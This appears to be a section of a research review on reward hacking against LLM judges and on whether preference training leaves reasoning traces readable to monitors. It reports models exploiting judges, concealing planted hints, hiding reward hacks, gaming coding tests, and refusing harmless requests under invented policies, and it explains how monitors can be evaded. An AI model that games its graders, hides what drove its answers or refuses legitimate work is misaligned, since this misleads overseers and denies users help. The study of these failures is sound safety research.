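In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and used its scores to train smaller Qwen judges, some of which reasoned before scoring and some of which did not. They then trained three chat models against these judges with reinforcement learning, for up to 1,200 steps.

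Most of the chat models trained against a judge that didn't reason eventually received the top score of 9 from that judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, but when the team read the answers, they found that the higher scores didn't mean the training had succeeded.

Training against a better judge taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tricks that worked on better judges. The model learned to refuse harmless requests. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it said that platform policy forbade writing essays, marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a policy to match. The team inspected more than 100 answers and found this strategy in all of them. The model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5, on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a test in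 which GPT-4.1 compares answers.

The team also trained a pairwise judge, which agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of pairs. The chat model wrote a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward was the share of the others it beat. The resulting Llama model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3, a much stronger OpenAI model. Its answers added requirements the user hadn't set, met them, and included repeated self-praise. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own, which counted against the rival answer.

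This is the clearest evidence that pairwise judging doesn't prevent reward hacking when a model can keep trying new answers. But the team used reinforcement learning rather than DPO, and the answers had no reasoning trace and were at most 2,048 tokens long.

A flaw in the judge isn't enough by itself, because the model has to write something that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

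$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting model writes a given empty pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 61% of the time earns about 6.2 rewards per step. A pattern with 63% acceptance that makes up only 0.3% of responses earns about 0.5.

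The team added 14 empty patterns at different rates to the fine-tuning data of a small Qwen model, then trained the model on mathematics problems against seven judges. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. When the team blocked that first pattern in two of the runs, another took hold only 10 to 20 steps later than the original had.

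Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where a false acceptance is often one of the few rewards available. It never happened with the most robust judge, or when the team left the patterns out of the fine-tuning data. In nearly 175,000 responses from the original model, only 19 matched any of the 14 patterns. For repeated preference training, this suggests checking both how often a model already writes a suspicious phrase and how much the phrase raises the chance of the judge's approval.

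### Length and luck in outcome reinforcement learning

Outcome reinforcement learning can avoid judges by checking final answers with a program, but the way it spreads the reward over tokens can still favour length. GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, compares the reward $R_i$ of each attempt with its group's average to get an advantage $A_i$, then divides that by the attempt's length $|o_i|$. Each token then gets the weight

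$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Dividing the advantage by the attempt's length gives each token a weight of −0.00029 in a wrong attempt of 2,000 tokens and −0.00007 in one of 8,000, so training pushes down each token of the longer failure only a quarter as hard. Among right attempts, the same division favours short ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and argued that it explains part of the growth in trace length that others had read as a sign of deeper reasoning.

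Dr. GRPO, a correction to GRPO, removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained with each method, responses got longer at first under both. With GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward's growth had slowed, while with Dr. GRPO they levelled off. Wrong answers were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

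Dividing by length removes a bias in DPO but creates one in GRPO. In GRPO, the score comes from the answer checker, and dividing by length only weakens the score's effect on each token of a long attempt.

Later papers disagree about how much this matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that models trained on both right and wrong responses wrote more than models trained only on right ones, which fits the explanation. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is modest in GRPO, because right and wrong attempts roughly balance, but stronger in a successor, GSPO.

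Rewarding correct answers can also reward bad reasoning. In the earlier problem about multiples of 3 and 5, a trace might count 34 multiples of 3 instead of 33, and seven multiples of 15 instead of six. The two mistakes cancel, so it still gets the right answer, 34 + 20 − 7 = 47. A trace with only the second mistake gets 46. If these two traces were paired and labeled by checking their answers against the key, the one with two mistakes would be labeled as chosen.

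Luck should average out over many problems, but a method that regularly finds answers without deriving them will keep earning rewards. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then check that it fits, since this earns more than giving up. The paper does not test this by training a model.

Scoring each step, an obvious remedy, creates shortcuts of its own. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), networks that score steps can give too much credit to plausible but wrong ones. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), researchers rewarded every sentence that was faithful to the source text, and the model learned to write correct sentences that added no information. To counter this, they added a penalty based on each sentence's similarity to the closest earlier one.

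### A reward for relying on reasoning

A developer might instead reward a model for relying on its reasoning. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, which had to follow a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Their reward was

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep}),$$

where dep is 1 if the model's decision after its full reasoning differs from its decision when they cut the reasoning short, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision earns 1, or 1.3 if it depends on the rest of the reasoning.

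The model behaves very differently without any reasoning text. With its reasoning mode off, it chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting the reasoning short can therefore turn a correct silence into speech only because text is missing, and the model earns the bonus whatever the text contained. When Mendi and Bent replaced the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, more decisions changed than when they left it out. The real reasoning had some effect, since keeping its first half brought decisions closer to those made with the full text.

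The shortcut was available, but there is no sign that the model learned it. The dependence that the reward targeted didn't increase, and decision quality differed by less than it did between repeated runs of the same training. The experiment used GRPO on a yes-or-no decision. But preference pairs could have the same flaw if a developer ranks traces with a faithfulness test, as Sun and colleagues did, and the test responds to the presence of reasoning text instead of its content.

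### How far checked answers help

Checking answers against a key blocks the crudest of these shortcuts. A program that compares numbers will reject "Thought process:" when the correct answer is 47, and when pairs are built from an answer key, confident wording can't make a trace with a wrong answer the chosen one. A developer can also combine rewards, giving correctness most of the weight and length or style only a little.

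The protection weakens when the attempts are all right or all wrong. *EFRame* (2025) describes how this happens in GRPO. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a short response earns an extra 0.1. If all eight attempts are wrong and four are short, the rewards are 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The advantages are then +1 and −1, the same as if the four short attempts were right and the four long ones wrong. The small size of the brevity bonus makes no difference in this group because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

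Preference pairs have a similar gap when both traces are right, and many questions have no answer that a program can check.

A reward for surface features doesn't always lead to padding. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reward gave a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning, without checking the answer. After training, the model averaged 6.1 lines on grade-school problems. Right answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and more of those lines contained arithmetic. This is evidence against simple padding, but lines beyond the third earned no extra reward.

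The most important tests for long traces appear to be missing. The Olmo 3, ThinkPO and LCPO results come from preference training on pairs that the developers built in advance, so they don't show what happens when a judge reads whole traces of thousands of tokens and picks the better one, over several rounds as the model changes. The chat experiments make it plausible in that setting that traces would grow longer and contain false claims to have checked work, but they don't show how quickly either would appear, or whether an answer key for some of the pairs would stop either.

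## Whether preference training leaves reasoning readable to monitors

Preference training changes the text that monitors read, usually for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Monitors look for some information that may not affect which trace wins a comparison, such as whether the model worked out its answer or copied it from the prompt. A false claim to have checked an answer can also mislead a monitor as easily as it can mislead a judge. Few researchers have directly measured how preference training affects monitoring, and many of the most detailed measurements come from reinforcement learning.

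### A clear trace that hides where its answer came from

Take the earlier problem of counting the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 100, and suppose that a stray tag in the prompt gives the answer as 48 instead of 47. The model writes this (invented) trace:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Allowing for the numbers in both lists, the total is 48.

The trace is legible, since anyone can follow it. Its coverage is poor because it omits how many numbers are in both lists, which the answer depends on. If the model answers 47 after someone deletes the tag, the trace is also unfaithful, because it shows a copied answer as the result of arithmetic.

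A monitor could still catch the model here, because a reader who subtracts the six numbers in both lists gets 47 and will wonder where 48 came from. Suppose the model adds that the lists share five numbers. Coverage improves, because the trace now shows every step to the answer, including 53 − 5 = 48. But the trace is no more faithful, and the monitor now has to recount the multiples of 15 to notice anything wrong.

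A judge model can score a reasoning trace's legibility and coverage by reading it. To test faithfulness, researchers usually have to change something, such as the prompt or the trace, and see what happens to the answer.

### Preferring traces that pass a faithfulness test

Sun and colleagues made faithfulness itself the preference. They took three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and sampled 40 traces for each multiple-choice question on science or logic. They scored the traces with one test at a time and applied DPO to the best and worst. They used six tests, the fifth of them only for evaluation because it was slow:

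| Test | What the researchers do | Sign of a faithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cut a third off the trace | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Adding Mistake | Put an error into one step and let the model continue | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Filler Token | Replace the trace with dots | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
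| CC-SHAP | Measure which words of the question influence the trace and which influence the answer | The same words matter for both |
| Parametric | Make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step | The answer changes |

The first four tests measure how far the model's score for its original answer falls. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the science questions, cutting a third off the trace lowered that score by 0.121 before training. After DPO on pairs ranked by this test, the same cut lowered it by 0.148, so the answers depended slightly more on the removed text.

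DPO improved the score on the test used to rank the traces in 29 of 30 combinations of model, question set and test, and imitating the chosen traces improved it in 26. Averaged over all the tests, the gain was 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with imitation. Both gains are small, but the rejected traces, which only DPO uses, seem to have helped.

Training that improved the score on one test did not reliably improve the others. When Sun and colleagues trained on one of the first four tests, using either DPO or imitation, scores on the other three improved in 96 of 144 cases. About half would have improved by chance if nothing carried over. Paraphrasing and Adding Mistake seemed to conflict, since training on Adding Mistake worsened the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. The likely reason is that Paraphrasing rewards keeping the same answer when the trace changes, while the other three tests reward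 changing it.

Training on the parametric test carried over better, improving the other scores in 47 of 55 cases. But this test took about 20 minutes per example on one high-end processor, because the researchers had to repeat the unlearning for every step. A trace with hundreds of steps would take far longer. The researchers also warn that the test is hard to apply to mathematics, where unlearning a number or an operator would disrupt unrelated calculations.

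Trace length hardly changed. The Qwen model's traces on the logic questions averaged 284 tokens before training and between 271 and 324 afterwards, and only training on Filler Token moved the average by more than 5%. DPO can therefore leave trace length nearly unchanged when the developer ranks traces by something other than length or general quality.

In one of the team's examples, the model's Early Answering score rose after DPO although its answer stayed wrong. The model was asked which wheel would stop a car quickest, and the right answer is the one with dry brake pads. Before DPO, it reasoned that dry pads give the most friction but chose the wet ones. After DPO, it still chose the wet ones but claimed that water increases friction by acting as a bonding agent. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.92 because the reasoning now led to the answer. The old trace was arguably more useful to a monitor,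 since its contradiction was easy to see.

Sun and colleagues didn't test whether a monitor could make better predictions after this training, and their traces are much shorter than a reasoning model's. Their experiment shows that DPO can shift measured faithfulness when the pairs are built for that purpose, but it provides little evidence about long traces or pairs built for other purposes.

### Planted hints before and after DPO

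In *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot looked for both behaviors as side effects of ordinary preference training. Dhoot tested public Olmo 3 checkpoints from after pretraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each prompt contained a metadata tag that gave a wrong option as the answer, a format taken from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). Each checkpoint attempted 100 questions 20 times each. When an attempt ended in the planted answer, a judge model decided whether the trace concealed the tag's influence.

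After SFT, the model followed the hint in just under a fifth of its attempts and concealed this in 43% of those cases. After DPO, it followed the hint slightly less often, but the concealed share rose above 50%. That share stayed about the same after reinforcement learning. A smaller run on the GPQA science questions gave noisier results in the same direction.

The style of the traces changed too. After SFT, the model most often worked out the right answer, noted that the tag gave a different one, and reluctantly switched to the planted answer. After DPO, it often changed a constant, a sign or a step of arithmetic without comment to reach the planted answer (42% of cases), or reinterpreted the question to make that answer correct (63%, with some overlap). Claude estimated these shares, and Dhoot found them consistent with a manual reading. Traces like these could do well on a test like Early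 Answering, because their steps do lead to the answer.

Dhoot writes that open self-doubt disappears under DPO, but doesn't say which version of Olmo 3 the checkpoints come from. This matters because the Think version was trained on pairs of long traces and the Instruct version on pairs of chat answers. If these are Think checkpoints, the claim can't be true of hesitant wording in general, because Kou and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Think model still wrote "wait" nearly four times per 1,000 tokens after DPO.

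The rise in concealment may also be less worrying than it looks. The percentages are shares of the attempts that followed the hint, and DPO made those attempts rarer. If, for example, the follow rate fell from 19% to 17% while the concealed share rose from 43% to 51%, concealed hint use would barely have changed, going from 8.2% to 8.7% of all attempts. DPO might mostly have removed cases where the model openly followed the hint.

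Some of the attempts that count as following the hint would have ended in the planted answer anyway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out how far this can distort a measurement. Let $p_1$ be how often the model gives the planted answer with the hint and $p_0$ how often it does so without it. At least a fraction $R$ of the planted answers must then be due to the hint. If a monitor flags a fraction $T$ of all the planted answers, the share of hint-caused ones that it catches, $r_c$, lies between two bounds:

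$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{T+R-1}{R}\right\} \;\le\; r_c \;\le\; \min\left\{1,\ \frac{T}{R}\right\}, \qquad R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}.$$

Suppose the model gives the planted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, so $R$ is 0.5, and the monitor flags half of the planted answers. It may have flagged all of the answers that the hint caused or none of them, so the bounds on the share it caught are 0 and 1, and the data can't narrow them. The metric that *Monitoring Monitorability* introduced for such tests equals the upper bound, so here it would give the monitor a perfect score.

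Dhoot kept questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint. On some of these questions, the model could have reached the planted answer without the hint, in which case there was no influence from the hint to conceal. It is hard to say how much this affects the comparison without knowing how often each checkpoint reaches the planted answer unaided.

When a hint gives the answer outright, a model can easily leave it out of the trace, because using it takes no working. Dhoot's earlier tests of eleven models found that models do write out the computation when a hint requires real computation. Models that conceal simple hints may therefore not conceal their reasoning on tasks where they need the trace to reach the answer.

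### Influences and reward hacks that traces leave out

Incomplete disclosure is common in finished models. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open models questions on contested topics, along with a clue to the user's own views. The clue was either in the user's message or in something a tool returned, such as an email. The team measured the follow rate $F$, which is how often the answer leaned the user's way, and the disclosure rate $V$, which is how often the trace of such an answer recorded a decision to tailor it. The share of all attempts with undisclosed tailoring is then

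$$U = F\,(1-V).$$

Every model disclosed its tailoring less often when the clue came from a tool. The largest difference, 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, was in a 32-billion-parameter Olmo Think model. But that model rarely followed clues from tools, so its rate of undisclosed tailoring remained low. Its disclosure rate alone would have made it look much worse, which is also the problem with the concealed shares in Dhoot's test.

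Gema and colleagues don't identify a cause in training. The 15 models differ in size, family and training, so comparing them can't separate the effect of DPO from everything else.

Leaving a reward hack out of a trace is more serious than leaving out a user's opinions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites Chen, Benton and colleagues for evidence that traces can fail to mention reward hacks. However, Gema and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale in the trace. A monitor could use the rationale to detect those hacks, but might miss many of the rest. As these papers report them, neither finding is evidence that preference training was the cause.

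### Whether the grader reads the trace

Pairwise training on whole outputs changes the trace no matter how the developer chose the pairs, because the loss covers every token. But the grader can judge the trace only if it sees it. In Thought Preference Optimization, the method in *Thinking LLMs*, the judge reads only the final response, not the thought before it. Training therefore doesn't penalize a thought that includes "I'm not sure this is right" unless such thoughts tend to come with worse responses.

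A judge that ranks whole traces is ranking the reasoning as well as the answer. Graders of chat answers mark down hedged answers, and judges of web agents accepted false reports of progress. If judges treat long traces the same way, the chosen traces will sound more confident than they should, and a monitor will see fewer signs of doubt. More generally, penalising traces that a monitor scores poorly can make traces less informative.

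If the judge can't see the reasoning trace, it can't reward sound steps. A developer who wants preference training to improve the reasoning itself therefore has reason to show the judge the trace, while one who wants to keep the trace useful for monitoring has reason to hide it.

Hiding the trace from supervision does not fully protect its readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites evidence that supervising only outputs can make traces less transparent, even on tasks outside the training data. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, lists such indirect effects among four threats to readable traces. The others are direct pressure on the trace, drift away from legible English, and a shift to reasoning in internal states instead of words.

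In both the Olmo 3 Think and ThinkPO pairs, traces were labeled by which model wrote them, so no judge read them. If Dhoot tested Olmo 3 Think, a grader's preferences did not cause the change in how it handled hints. The change could have come from learning the larger Qwen model's habits or from unlearning some of the smaller one's.

Grading traces doesn't always do obvious harm. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some traces during reinforcement learning, and investigated the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the evidence that this did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. That is reassuring about one accident, but a developer who ranks whole traces is deliberately grading the reasoning in every pair.

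### What shorter traces leave out

Developers often use preference pairs to shorten reasoning traces, which may remove text that a monitor needs. The best measurement of this effect comes from reinforcement learning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes training GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, with a reward that favoured shorter traces among correct attempts. A judge model rated each trace's legibility and coverage from 0 to 4, and the monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two ratings. A trace rated 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage scores 2, and a trace rated 0 for either scores 0.

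| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The score fell on all three tests and kept falling as training went on, but it fell much less than the length of the traces. On GPQA-Diamond, the average trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24 while the score fell by about 8%, so most of the lost sentences can't have been essential for following the reasoning.

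However, a high score means only that a reader can follow a path from the question to the output. The model may have taken a different path. In the invented example, the version where the two lists share five numbers could score close to 4. The team therefore also checked how many traces contained at least one passage that clearly changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the share fell from 41.9% to 37.4% with compression, but this difference could be due to chance.

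It is unclear how far this applies to preference training. The studies that used preference pairs to shorten traces often removed a similar share of the text, but they measured accuracy and length, not coverage or legibility. In most of their pairs, the chosen trace was a complete solution that the model had written without pressure to be brief, so it may have kept its explanations. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can keep pushing a model towards traces shorter than any it would have written before. However, Pan and colleagues found that DPO can lead a model to use fewer words in each step, which could make traces harder to follow even when no step is missing.

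*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, so training that favors long traces, as ThinkPO does, might help a monitor. The effect probably depends on what the extra text contains.

### Rewarding traces that predict the output

The team behind *Monitorability Is Trainable* also tried to restore what compression had removed. Their objective is based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. The model writes $n$ traces for a prompt, each followed by an output. Let $q_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ when it comes after trace $k$, and let $L_i$ be the number of tokens in output $i$. The reward for trace $i$ is then

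$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{q_{ii}}{\bar q_i}, \qquad \bar q_i = \frac{q_{i1}+q_{i2}+\cdots+q_{in}}{n}.$$

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three other traces. The average over the four traces is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally probable after all four traces, the reward is zero, because reading the trace would not help predict the output.

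The team caps the rewards so that the most informative quarter of the traces all earn the same reward, which concentrates training on the less informative ones. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace. Otherwise the model could raise its reward by developing a private code in which ordinary phrases stand for particular outputs. Training uses no monitor and no labels of good or bad behaviour.

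Applied to the most compressed model, this training recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond, bringing the score to about 3.66, and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro it recovered 42.4% and kept 82.2%. The recovery was weakest on AIME, at 23.6%, even though less of the token savings remained there.

Because the traces also grew longer, the team trained control models with a reward for every extra token. In the compression experiment, the control was competitive with the full method. Much of the 56.3% may therefore come from writing more.

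Length doesn't explain the results in the team's other experiments. In one, they started with a coding model that gamed its tests and rarely revealed it, so a monitor reading the traces caught 1.4% of the cases of gaming. After training with the new objective, the model gamed its tests much less often, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cases that remained. In a control with traces of nearly the same average length (233 tokens against 237), the monitor caught 3.9%.

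The team also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which several groups have made more or less verbose with preference pairs. A monitor read part of the model's trace on a harmful request and predicted whether the response would be safe. On one set of requests, the monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% after training, while the traces became about 11% shorter. Rewarding length lowered the accuracy to 58.6%. These traces were limited to 500 tokens, far shorter than the model's usual ones.

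A model could also satisfy the objective by copying its final answer into the trace. When the team deleted such copies, the monitorability scores hardly changed.

All of this work used reinforcement learning, but a developer could rank sampled traces by the same quantity and apply DPO to pairs of the best and worst, much as Sun and colleagues did with tests of faithfulness. Those pairs would probably differ in length as well, so they would need a length control too.

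Fu and colleagues trained models to describe how a hint, a new piece of evidence or pressure to deceive had affected them. Their data contain pairs of prompts, with and without the influence, but the model never learns to prefer one response to another. In their supervised method, a copy of the model with extra guidance writes traces that explain the influence, and the model learns to imitate them without the guidance. Another method uses reinforcement learning with rewards from judge models, and a third has the guided copy correct traces as the model writes them.

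All three methods generally raised monitorability scores on a benchmark of twelve tasks, but some gains depend on which bound the score uses. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on one task, the score rose by 12.45 points using the upper bound but fell by 6.22 using the lower bound.

Gema and colleagues warn that training for disclosure could teach models to write formulaic phrases instead of recording what actually influenced them. Preference pairs seem especially prone to this. If the chosen traces all contain a sentence such as "The user's email suggests this view, so I'll follow it", a model could lower its loss by writing that sentence more often, whether or not the email had any effect. To prevent this, the rejected traces would need to include some in which the sentence is false.

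### What is changing in the newest models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

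One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only by explicitly telling models to omit content, so the result doesn't show how often they do so unprompted. These results compare finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of one training stage.

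OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) separately examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Models that predict text better after pretraining can do more without a reasoning trace, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their traces contain. The study doesn't cover preference training, so it provides no evidence on whether preference training makes traces harder to monitor. The finding about model-generated data may still be relevant, because the traces used in preference pairs are often written by models.

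Results on post-training as a whole also leave it unclear whether preference training would increase or decrease control over traces. In an earlier study of open models, OpenAI found that this control fell quickly with more post-training, but the newer study finds that reinforcement learning can increase it.

The main reason to expect traces to stay informative on hard problems is that transformers, the networks behind these models, have to write out their reasoning when a task is difficult enough, as Korbak explains. When a model can solve a problem without a trace, it depends less on the text, so preference training can change more of what the trace reveals without hurting accuracy. The jump from 6 minutes to 40 suggests that models can solve a growing number of problems without a trace.
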